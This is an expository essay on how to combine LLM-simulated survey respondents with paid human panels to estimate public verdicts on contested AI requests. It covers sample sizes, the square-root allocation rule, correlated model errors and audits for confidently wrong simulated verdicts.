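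The number of human judgments needed, and the best way to divide them among cases and people, depend on the objective. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated two systems, one that answers like a fresh sample of human raters and one that does the same but answers at random 30% of the time. They then looked for the smallest number of human judgments that would show the second system to be worse at the 5% significance level. On 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, comparing majority labels took 5,000 judgments, with 40 people per conversation. Comparing the distributions of labels took 1,000, with 100 people on each of ten conversations. A system that answers at random 30% of the time is easy to detect, so subtler differences would need more judgments.

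The number of different people matters as well as the number of judgments. Suppose panel members differ in how readily they approve of anything, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If 300 people judge 20 cases each, these differences raise the standard error of the batch average from 0.55 to about 0.8 points, and giving the same people more cases barely reduces the added error. Pandita and colleagues found a similar effect in social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When their simulation allowed for the same people rating a whole batch, the number of judgments needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500.

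Some cases also need more people than others. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that a model can predict moderately well how much people will disagree about an item, and suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion. But models often underestimate disagreement on the items where people take opposing sides, so a developer who relied on such predictions would probably assign too few people to the most divisive requests.

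### Estimates for subgroups

A developer may also want to know whether groups such as religious and non-religious people reach different verdicts. The precision of a group's verdict share depends on how many of its members answer, so each group needs about as many people as a sample of the whole public would. A random sample of 30 contains only about three members of a group that makes up 10% of the population. Asking 30 people from each of four groups takes 120 people per case, so the budget covers only 50 cases. Even then, if each group is split about evenly, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 13 points (9.1 × √2), and a study would fail to detect a real difference of 20 points more often than not.

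Quotas let the developer recruit extra people from a small group, but they make the overall estimate less precise. Suppose a group that makes up 10% of the population fills 50 of 100 places instead of 10. The standard error for that group falls from 15.8 to 7.1 points. The developer then has to give its members less weight in the overall share, and the standard error of that share rises from 5.0 to 6.4 points, as though only 61 people had answered.

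Hu and colleagues found that predictions got worse when models had to imitate a particular group, so simulated panelists are probably a poor way to fill in the small groups. It seems better to choose in advance a short list of cases where group differences matter, and to recruit enough people for those.

### Running the panel

The cost of a judgment depends mostly on how long it takes. If panel members earn $12 an hour and spend two minutes on each case, each judgment costs 40 cents in pay, or $2,400 for all 6,000. If recruiting and briefing each person costs another $3, the total comes to 55 cents per judgment in sessions of 20 cases and $1 in sessions of five. Paying for the expected number of minutes seems better than paying a flat fee per case, which would reward people for rushing through the long ones.

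Longer sessions cost less per judgment, but 20 cases take 40 minutes and people get tired. If a tenth of the answers to a case become random, a true approval of 80% will look like 77%. On any case with a clear majority, random answers make the public look more divided than it is. When everyone sees the cases in the same order, the careless answers accumulate on the last few. Giving each person a random order spreads them out. It also lets the developer check for fatigue by comparing the answers a case gets early in a session with those it gets late.

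Some people will leave before the end. If 15% of the 300 members leave halfway through, the developer loses 450 judgments and should have recruited about 324 people. Replacing them is not enough if they leave for a reason connected with the cases. People who object to graphic content may well quit when they see it, and approval among those who stay will then be too high. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, point out that if the people who answer and the full set of simulated panelists represent different populations, the correction can be biased unless the developer reweights the answers. The developer should therefore record who left and at which case, and compare their earlier answers with those of the people who stayed.

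Panel members should not see the simulated verdict before giving their own. Suppose the simulator predicts 70% approval, the true figure is 50%, and seeing the prediction moves the panel a quarter of the way towards it. The panel then reports 55%. The developer concludes that the simulator was off by 15 points when it was off by 20, and no statistical correction can recover the other five. Chan and colleagues avoided this by collecting their workers' answers first. The developer should also not tell members that a case reached them because the simulator's prediction was uncertain, since that suggests the answer is hard or controversial.

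### Rectification difficulty

After choosing which cases to send to people, a developer can still assign more people to some cases than to others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) works out the best number of people for each case when each person who answers has a digital twin. It applies prediction-powered inference within a single question, using the twins to correct for which people happened to answer.

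Let Y be a person's verdict on a case (1 for yes, 0 for no) and f the verdict that the person's twin predicts. The estimated verdict share is

average of Y + λ × (average of f over all twins − average of f over the twins of the people who answered),

where λ is again the weight on the simulator, here between 0 and 1. Suppose half of the 40 people who answer accept a response. Their twins accept it 60% of the time, while the full set of twins accepts it 55% of the time. The sample probably contains slightly too many people of the accepting kind. With λ at 0.5, the estimate moves from 50% to 47.5%.

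The rectification difficulty, A, is the variance of Y − λf when λ has the value that makes this variance smallest. If the developer has many more twins than people, the variance of the estimated share is A/n, where n is the number of people who answer. When the best λ lies between 0 and 1,

A = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between people's verdicts and their twins'. A can never be larger than Var(Y), the variance when λ is zero.

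A simulator's accuracy is a poor guide to A. If every twin predicts the population average, the average prediction is exactly right, but A is the full human variance because the predictions can't show whether the sample leans one way. If every twin answers one point too high on a seven-point scale, every prediction is wrong, but A is zero because the error is the same for everyone and one human answer would reveal it. Among 14 kinds of task in *Twin-2K-500*, the twins' accuracy was fourth highest on anchoring, which tests whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates. Even so, the best weight on their anchoring predictions was only about 0.01.

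Many real simulators provide little of the information this method needs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculated the best λ for 68 questions from *Twin-2K-500* and for 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large US political survey. It was zero for 26 of the 68 and 40 of the 133. Using λ = 1 for every question would have raised the average variance on *Twin-2K-500* from 0.110 to 0.123, so the corrected estimates would have been worse than estimates from human answers alone.

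In the election survey, the zeros were concentrated on contested topics, including seven of the nine questions about Gaza, five of the eight about Ukraine, and the presidential vote. On these questions, the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same answer for every respondent. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences. The prompts also contained only basic demographics and party registration, so richer personas might do better. Still, these questions are the study's closest match to contested requests, so they give a reason to expect high values of A.

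### The square-root rule

Let q label a case. The developer wants to make the weighted sum of the variances, Σ w_q A_q / n_q, as small as possible without spending more than the budget. The best allocation is

n_q ∝ √(w_q A_q / c_q),

where

- n_q is the number of people who judge case q
- w_q is the importance of a precise estimate for that case
- A_q is its rectification difficulty
- c_q is the cost of one person's judgment on it.

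The developer scales all the n_q up or down together until Σ c_q n_q equals the budget. The square root comes from diminishing returns. Adding one person to a case reduces its term in the sum by about w_q A_q / n_q², or w_q A_q / (c_q n_q²) per dollar. If the reduction per dollar were larger for one case than for another, moving money to the first case would lower the sum, so at the best allocation the reduction per dollar must be the same for all cases. This makes n_q proportional to √(w_q A_q / c_q).

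For example, a budget of 80 answers might be split between two yes-or-no cases that have equal weights and costs and on which the public is evenly divided. The variance of people's verdicts is then 0.25 on both. If the correlation between twins and people is 0.8 on the first case, A = 0.25 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.09. If it is zero on the second, A = 0.25. The answers are split in proportion to the square roots of A, which are 0.3 and 0.5, so 30 people judge the first case and 50 judge the second.

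| Plan | First case | Second case | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people each, human answers only | 0.25/40 = 0.00625 | 0.25/40 = 0.00625 | 0.0125 |
| 40 people each, corrected with twins | 0.09/40 = 0.00225 | 0.25/40 = 0.00625 | 0.0085 |
| 30 and 50 people, corrected with twins | 0.09/30 = 0.0030 | 0.25/50 = 0.0050 | 0.0080 |

Moving ten people cuts the sum by about 6%. Most of the improvement over human answers alone comes from the first case, where the twins have a correlation of 0.8, far higher than twins usually achieve in practice. Across the *Twin-2K-500* questions, the correction reduced the variance by only about 4% on average, which is what a correlation of 0.2 would give.

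The same rule works for subgroups if the developer treats each group's verdict on a case as a separate item with its own weight, cost and difficulty. It also works for blocks of cases. Panel members usually judge a whole session of cases, so it may be easier to vary the number of people per session than per case. The difficulty of a block is the weighted sum of the difficulties of its cases.

### What reallocation saves

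Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the rule by treating all of each survey's respondents as the public and repeatedly drawing small samples from them. They compared the rule's mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimated and true answers) with that of a conventional survey, which puts each question to the same number of people and uses no simulator.

| Reduction in mean squared error | *Twin-2K-500* | Cooperative Election Study |
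|---|---|---|
| Correction with twins, equal numbers of people | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Correction and square-root rule, predicted difficulties | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Correction and square-root rule, true difficulties | 14.5% | 17.1% |

An 11.4% reduction corresponds to about 11% of the human answers. Reallocation accounts for most of the gain on both surveys, contributing 7.8 of the 11.4 points on the first and 9.0 of the 10.5 on the second.

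However, the simulator contributes less to this gain than the framework suggests. On *Twin-2K-500*, reallocating people according to the true variance of human answers, without a simulator, reduced the error by 10.5%. Ye, Lyu and Tao calculate that, on a similar set of answers to the same 68 questions, using human variance in place of A in the rule would make the result only 0.24% worse. The rule mostly assigns people to questions on which human answers vary a lot, and researchers can often recognise those questions without a simulator. In the election survey, some questions also had more weight than others. The square-root rule takes these weights into account and the conventional survey doesn't, so anyone who knew the weights could get part of that gain without a simulator.

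The gain would probably be smaller still on contested requests. The *Twin-2K-500* questions mix yes-or-no choices with rating scales, and A ranges from 0.024 to 0.239. A varies much less among yes-or-no verdicts from a divided public. If the twins don't help, and half of the cases are split 50–50 and half 80–20, A is 0.25 for the first half and 0.16 for the second. The rule then assigns five people to each 50–50 case for every four it assigns to each 80–20 case, which reduces the total variance by only 1.2% compared with equal numbers.

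Differences in importance and judging time can matter more. A case that is four times as important should get twice as many people, and one that takes four times as long to judge should get half as many. When Ye, Lyu and Tao gave the *Twin-2K-500* questions unequal weights, their method's error at 2,000 answers was between 3% and 15% lower than with equal numbers of people for each question. The hard part is setting the weights, because the rule can't supply them and someone has to judge the consequences of a wrong default.

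### Predicting difficulty before asking anyone

A developer can calculate A only after people have answered, which is too late to plan the panel. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore predict A from past questions.

1. For each past question with both human and simulated answers, calculate A.
2. Turn the wording of the question and its answer options into an embedding, and add simple features such as the number of options.
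3. Fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of A from these features.
4. Apply the regression to the new questions and put the predicted values into the square-root rule.

To test this, they held out whole groups of related questions, so that the training data contained no near-copies of the test questions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.73 on *Twin-2K-500* and 0.48 on the more varied election survey. A regression trained on the election survey still reached a correlation of 0.52 on *Twin-2K-500*, although the subject matter and the language model were different. Using its predictions reduced the error by 9.6%.

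Bad predictions waste panel time but don't bias the results, because the final estimates use only the new human answers and the matching simulated ones. If every predicted A is within a factor of two of the truth, this waste raises the total variance by at most 12.5% over the lowest possible. Predictions that are all too high by the same factor waste nothing, because the rule depends only on the ratios between them.

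An alternative is a pilot, in which the developer asks a few people about every case, estimates A from their answers and allocates the rest of the budget accordingly. This did surprisingly badly. With 2,000 answers for 68 questions, a pilot of ten people per question used a third of the budget and made the error 4.6% higher than in the conventional survey, because ten answers are too few to estimate a variance well. A pilot of 20 reduced the error by 8.7% but left only a third of the budget to allocate.

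A developer with no archive of contested requests could start with a regression trained on political surveys. But the difficulty of yes-or-no cases seems to vary little, so I expect that assigning the same number of people to each case would work nearly as well for a first batch.

### Learning difficulty during fielding

Ye, Lyu and Tao developed a later method that needs no archive. It starts with three answers per question and updates its estimates of λ and A after each new answer. The next person then gets the question with the highest value of

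w × (estimated A + bonus) / (c × n²),

where the bonus is larger for questions with few answers so far. Without it, a question that looked easy by chance might never get another look. A developer who fields the panel in waves can recalculate the values between waves instead of after every answer.

On the *Twin-2K-500* questions, the method matched the precision of equal allocation with up to 4.5% fewer answers. In a synthetic test where difficulty varied more, it needed up to 22.7% fewer. But equal allocation did better on the real data when there were fewer than about 24 answers per question.

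The problem came mainly from the 25 yes-or-no questions. If the public is evenly divided, the first three people all give the same answer a quarter of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the method moves on to other questions while its estimate for this one is still badly wrong. Larger bonuses, or pulling each estimated variance towards a typical value, reduce the problem. When Ye, Lyu and Tao artificially halved the spread of difficulties (on a logarithmic scale), equal allocation had the lowest error of any practical method at 2,000 answers.

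In the running example, all the cases are yes-or-no and probably similar in difficulty. With six or ten people per case, the developer should assign the same number to each case. With 30 or more, adjusting the numbers as answers come in might save a few per cent, mostly where cases differ in importance or cost.

### Choosing between a cheap rater and an expensive one

The methods so far take the number of cases as given. A developer who can draw as many user requests as needed also has to decide how many to simulate and what fraction to send to people. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for a cheap rater that rates every example and an expensive one that rates only some. The goal is to estimate the expensive rater's average rating as precisely as possible for a given total cost.

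If every example has the same chance of going to the expensive rater, the best chance is

p = √( (c_cheap / c_expensive) × E / (V − E) ),

where E is the mean squared error of the cheap ratings and V is the variance of the expensive ones. When E is close to V or larger, the cheap rater is no help, and the developer should pay for expensive ratings only.

For yes-or-no verdicts that split evenly overall, V is 0.25 and E is the fraction of verdicts the simulator gets wrong. Suppose a human judgment costs 100 times as much as a simulated one.

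| Simulated verdicts that are wrong | Share to send to people | Cost compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 88% |
| 25% or more | 100% | 100% |

The saving disappears quickly as the simulator gets worse. On a single evenly divided case, it would probably be small even with an excellent simulator. Suchecki and Florès's personas predict about 19% of the variation in people's attitudes. A simulator that used everything in them would have an E of about 0.20 and would save roughly 11%. The saving can be larger for averages over many different cases, because the simulator can also predict which responses nearly everyone accepts.

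Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version in which the chance of using the expensive rater varies between examples. This chance follows the selection rule of Zrnic and Candès until the expected error reaches a threshold, above which the expensive rater always decides.

The largest savings came from a test that used AI ratings in place of human ones to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's responses to Claude 2.1's. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model trained to predict those verdicts. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the varying-chance method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. Its settings were learned from comparisons between other models.

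On a question-answering task where people supplied the expensive ratings, both versions still beat human ratings alone, but varying the chance added little. The cheap rater's estimates of its own uncertainty were not very accurate and varied too little across examples. A small model can learn to predict a larger model's verdicts much more easily than those of a divided public, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how much panel time a developer would save.

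The formulas also assume an unlimited supply of examples. In the running example, the batch is fixed at 1,000 cases and the simulated verdicts already exist, so the developer has nothing to trade off and should just spend the panel budget. The method is more useful for monitoring a live system, where the developer can decide each week how many new requests to simulate and how many of those to send to people.

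## Finding cases where the simulator is confident and wrong

Suppose the simulator predicts 95% approval in two cases, with the same confidence in each. The public would approve by 95 to 5 in one case and divide evenly in the other. A rule that refers cases based on the simulator's doubt has to accept both or refer both. Only human answers can show which case is which, and the rule uses those answers on cases where the simulator is less confident.

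*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls errors like the second one unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are errors that a model makes with low confidence, and referral by doubt is good at finding them.

Some confident errors are expected. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that earlier searches counted every error above a confidence threshold, typically 65%, although a model whose confidence exactly matched its accuracy would still be wrong on 35% of the cases where it was 65% confident. They look for overconfidence, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If the simulator is 95% confident about each of 800 verdicts, about 40 should be wrong, so 100 wrong verdicts would mean that it is overconfident.

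### Where confident errors come from

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes about public opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared predictions that models made almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points too high, and two models predicted more than 80%. Internet access did not consistently improve the predictions. The models are now old, the questions were simple, and similar post-training could explain the bias as well as shared data could. But a developer who only compared the nine predictions with one another could not have seen that they were all too high.

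Personas can add errors about how groups differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real participants in a US survey and an international one. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Suchecki and Florès found the same over-determination. It can mislead decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to pick the group that leaned furthest towards an answer, they got the wrong group in about half of the US comparisons and most of the international ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well when asked for it directly, so a check on the average would have looked reassuring despite these errors.

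Post-training can push a whole simulated panel towards one answer. Hu and colleagues found that it concentrates probability on a single option, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make certain viewpoints resistant to change across contexts. A panel of 200 simulated respondents may therefore agree almost unanimously on an answer that few people would give.

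Public opinion also changes after a model's training ends. If a court ruling or a scandal has recently shifted opinion, a simulator may confidently predict the opinion people held before it. Older shifts seem to be less of a problem. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares several waves of survey data and finds that models match the latest wave best, perhaps because the people who rate their answers in training are living today.

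Finally, an average can hide a large error for a small group. Suppose a religious minority makes up a tenth of the public, and 50% of them would accept a response that 95% of everyone else would accept. Overall approval is 90.5%, so a prediction of 95% for everyone is only 4.5 points too high overall, but 45 points too high for the minority. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study of Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

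### Five distortions in digital twins

Several of these problems persist when the simulator knows a lot about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited participants from *Twin-2K-500* to take part in 19 new studies and put the same questions to their digital twins. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, which they compare to the error from asking only about ten people. Across people, the correlation between human and twin answers averaged 0.20. It was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially desirable. Contested requests often have both features.

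They then identified five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to what the model would answer with no persona at all. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping, and the two show up together in the average distance between a twin's answer and three others, as a share of the answer scale:

| Twin with the full persona compared with | Average distance |
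|---|---|
| A simulated person with the same demographics and nothing else | 13% |
| The model with no personal information | 18% |
| The real person | 25% |

The twins had read hundreds of their person's answers, and still resembled a demographic stereotype more than they resembled the person.

The third distortion, representation bias, is that twins imitate some people better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A panel of twins is therefore probably least reliable for people with strong views, who matter a good deal in contested cases.

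The fourth is ideological bias. Twins were more inclined than their human counterparts to think that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online targeting less intrusive. This pro-technology bias is especially worrying here because a panel of twins may judge an AI system's behaviour too leniently.

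The last is hyper-rationality. Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and favoured answers that reflect strong quantitative reasoning. They also behaved differently in famous experiments than in new ones. For example, twins were strongly swayed by the default in a classic experiment on default options, as people are, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The classic result was probably in the models' training data. A developer who tests a simulator on well-known questions may therefore trust it too much, so audits should use new cases.

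Changing the model didn't remove the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best results from GPT-4.1.

### Why agreement proves little

A second model can catch a simulator's confident errors only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. Replacing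 a weak second simulator with a strong one will probably reduce its errors, but a larger proportion of those that remain will be shared with the first simulator.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because certain wrong answers tempt nearly everyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the other models' answers. After this correction, 38 newer models still shared wrong answers more often than chance across ten benchmarks. The excess was about half as large for pairs of models with the least similar writing patterns (measured with a compression program) as for pairs with the most similar patterns. Differences in the meaning of what the models wrote did not predict the excess. It seems better to measure how two models differ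 than to assume that models from different brands are independent.

With yes-or-no verdicts, two simulators that are both wrong necessarily agree. If each gets the majority wrong on a fraction e of cases, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

P(both wrong) = e² + r × e(1 − e).

If each simulator is wrong on e = 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and both are right on 81%, so about 1% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of cases and about 7% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, which is not much better than the 10% from a single simulator.

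Adding more models soon stops helping. If every pair of n equally accurate models has an error correlation of r, their average prediction is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth 1.3. Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

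These correlations can overstate the problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against human ratings. If a human rating was unusual, all the models would appear to err in the same direction. An audit with ten people per case has the same flaw, because an unrepresentative sample of ten makes every simulator look wrong at once.

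A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit by Ding (2026), 53 members of a graduate course ran models on hard questions and drew 50 answers to each. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate overall, reached 80% agreement in 62% of the runs, and its answer was wrong in 36% of those.

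Repeating the test would not have exposed most of these errors. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the science questions for everyone who ran it, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Its consistency came partly from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. In a smaller test with three Claude models, the most consistent model was again not the most accurate, and GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six of 46 questions wrong. A few questions may have had a faulty answer key.

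### What carries over to opinions

The 48% doesn't estimate how often a current simulator is wrong about the public, because the questions in these tests had right answers, Ding's were deliberately hard, and the models are no longer the newest. Newer models may also have improved more on science than on predicting opinion, because a model can work out a physics answer by reasoning but needs information about people to predict what they would say.

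The reason agreement failed still applies here. Fifty samples from one model, or one sample from each of several similar models, add very little new evidence about the public. The Harris predictions show that models can share an error about opinion as well as about facts. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens on contested requests. Developers can still borrow Ding's shuffling test, which takes very little compute. They swap the order of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and distrust any verdict that changes.

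### A random audit

The most direct check is to have people judge a random sample of the cases the simulator is confident about. In the running example, the developer samples 60 of the 800 confident cases and has ten people judge each. That takes 600 judgments, or 10% of the budget.

Suppose the simulator predicts 95% approval on all of them. The developer flags a case if at most seven of the ten people approve. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a flag:

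| True approval | Chance that the rule flags the case |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

The rule catches about 95% of cases on which the public is evenly divided and wrongly flags about 1% of correct predictions. It is much worse at catching cases where the simulator predicts the correct majority but overestimates its size.

The right cut-off depends on how extreme the prediction is. If the simulator predicts 80% approval, flagging cases where seven or fewer of ten people approve would flag about a third of correct predictions. Lowering the cut-off to five reduces that to 3%, but catches only 62% of cases where people are actually evenly split. Ten people are enough to check extreme predictions, but moderate ones need larger groups.

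A false-flag rate of about 1% produces an average of 0.7 false flags over 60 cases, so about half of all audits of a perfect simulator would flag at least one case. The developer should put each flagged case to another 30 people and estimate the verdict share from their answers alone. The first ten answers are biased because a low count triggered the flag. For example, when true approval is 80%, the flagged samples average 65%.

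If people could check each case perfectly and found no errors in 60, the highest error rate e that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

(1 − e)^60 = 0.05,

which gives e = 4.9%, or about 39 of the 800 cases. Ten people don't check perfectly, so the developer has to divide this figure by the chance of catching an error. If the errors are all even splits, the bound rises only to 5.2%. If they are cases with 70% approval, it is 7.9%, and with 80% approval it is 15%. An audit without flags is good evidence that few evenly divided cases are hiding among the confident ones, and much weaker evidence that the predicted shares are accurate.

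When the audit does flag some cases, the developer can estimate the error rate as

(share flagged − false-flag rate) / (chance of catching an error − false-flag rate).

If it flags three of the 60 and the errors are even splits, the estimate is (5% − 1.2%) / (94.5% − 1.2%) ≈ 4%. The 95% interval is wide, from almost zero to about 14%.

The same 600 judgments could instead cover 120 cases with five people each. Flagging cases with three or fewer approvals catches 81% of even splits, and an audit with no flags would mean that even splits make up at most about 3% of the confident cases. But even a perfect simulator would have at least one case flagged 94% of the time, so this plan makes sense only if the developer has panel time left for follow-up. If the developer has already sent randomly chosen confident cases to people to correct an average, those cases can also count towards the audit,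 as long as enough people judged each one.

### Audits by topic and group

If the 800 confident cases cover ten equal topics, a random audit of 60 includes about six from each. Finding no errors in six cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to 39% for that topic, so the audit can support a conclusion about the whole batch but not about any one topic.

The developer should therefore draw extra cases from topics where mistakes would be harmful or where the simulator has little relevant data, such as recent events. Suppose 40 of the 800 cases concern a new law, and the simulator is wrong on 30% of them. A random audit would include about three of these cases, and there is a 34% chance that the simulator got all three right. Twenty cases from that topic would almost certainly include an error. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer then weights each topic's error rate by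 its share of the 800 cases.

Errors about small groups are harder to find. If a group makes up a tenth of the public, a panel of ten includes only one member on average. In the religious minority example, the rule would flag the case only about 6% of the time. Pooling answers across cases helps if the group differs from the prediction on many of them. Sixty audited cases give about 60 answers from the minority, and 30 approvals would stand out against a prediction of 57. If the group differs on only one topic, there may be only six relevant answers, so the developer has to recruit more of its members for that topic.

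The audit should also look for large differences between groups that appear in the simulated answers but not in the human ones. Chen and colleagues found that, with some models, up to 41% of comparisons on the international survey showed a simulated gap of at least 25 points between groups where the real gap was 10 points or less. A developer who adjusted an AI system's behaviour for a group because of such a gap would be responding to a disagreement that is small or absent among real people.

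### Searching where errors cluster

Random audits waste effort when errors are rare and clustered. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a search method that learns where errors are likely to be. It works on any model that gives a verdict and a confidence score.

1. Collect the cases that received a particular verdict with high confidence, for example those that the simulator expects the public to accept.
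2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description, such as the words that its cases have in common.
3. Obtain a human label for one random case from each group.
4. Choose the next group by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus for groups with few labels. Label a random case from the group with the highest total.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out. The payoff is 1 for a confident error and 0 for a correct verdict, minus a charge for the cost of the label.

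Step 4 is a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler who has to choose between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try the others to find out which it is. For a group with n labels out of t in total, the bonus is roughly

√(2 × ln t / n),

so it shrinks as the group gets more labels. Slot machines don't run out of prizes, but a group of cases runs out of errors as people find them. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give less weight to older results. The weight is the number of unlabelled cases left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in.

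In one test, a model learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. It then confidently labelled pale dogs as cats. The search for such errors kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped the white cats. It did better than random selection and better than picking cases with the lowest confidence or the least similarity to the training data.

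This example suits the method unusually well because removing whole categories from the training data produces grouped errors. The search depends on errors being concentrated in particular groups and on the developer having features that separate those groups. For contested requests, useful features might be the topic, the type of user, and the main consideration on each side. Features based on wording alone are not enough, as Schröder and colleagues showed with their changed moral scenarios.

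A small budget also limits what the search can find. With ten groups, 60 cases, no charge for labels and errors in only one group, the bonus formula gives that group about 14 cases if half of its verdicts are wrong, and each of the others about five. If only 20% of its verdicts are wrong, it gets about eight. Each case needs ten people, because one person's answer can't show whether a predicted verdict share is wrong.

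Maurer and Bennette propose a different reward, which grows with the confidence of the error. For an error at confidence c it is ln(1/(1 − c)), or about 1.0 at 65% and 4.6 at 99%. They also subtract a penalty when large areas are far from any error found so far, which encourages the search to spread out. They changed the reward because they had retested another guided search and found that checking the least confident cases beat it on that search's own measure of success. A search that gets the same credit for every error can look successful by finding easy errors near the threshold.

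Guided search can't replace the random audit. It targets cases where errors are likely, so the share of errors among those cases overstates the error rate. The developer should keep the 60 random cases separate and use only those to estimate how often confident verdicts are wrong.

### Paying people to find failures

People can also look for failures themselves, including in kinds of request that the developer's batch doesn't contain. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that would fool systems for detecting hate speech and adult content. Other people then judged whether the system had made a mistake.

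In the first design, workers had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether a page had counted, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the system began to show its classification at once, they found it easiest to submit harmless pages that it had labelled as hateful, which was the less serious error. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the system was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then split the task in two, one for each type of error, and tied pay to the system's confidence. A page that the system had misjudged with full confidence earned 50 cents, and less confident errors earned proportionally less.

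They compared the results with a standard check that samples pages evenly across levels of confidence:

| Share of checked pages that were errors | Standard check | Paid search |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

The kind of error matters more than the count. In a quarter of the errors from the paid search, the system had been fully confident that the page was harmless, while the standard check mostly found errors where the system had been close to the right answer. The errors from the paid search also had patterns in common, because a model trained on some of those pages could classify the others well. The same model did poorly on the errors from the standard check, which suggests that the two methods find different problems.

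*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more guidance. An algorithm describes the model's confident predictions with simple rules, and workers then look for examples that contradict a rule. For a simulator, the rule might be "the public accepts a refusal when a request involves someone else's private data". A worker might try to contradict it with a request from a parent or a carer.

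Contested requests make this method more expensive. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the right label once they knew it, so a trained judge could settle each claim. Checking a claim that the simulator has misjudged the public takes at least ten people, which costs $4 or more at the pay rates used earlier, far more than a 50-cent bonus. Workers may also submit cases where they disagree with the simulator and wrongly assume that the public agrees with them. They also have an incentive to invent bizarre requests that no user would make. The developer should accept only plausible requests, perhaps ask workers to explain whom the simulator has misjudged, and send only the most convincing submissions to the panel.

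### Repeating the checks

An audit covers one simulator and one public at one time, and either can change. A developer who updates the language model can rerun all 1,000 cases at little cost to see which verdicts changed. To find out whether the public has changed, the developer has to ask people again.

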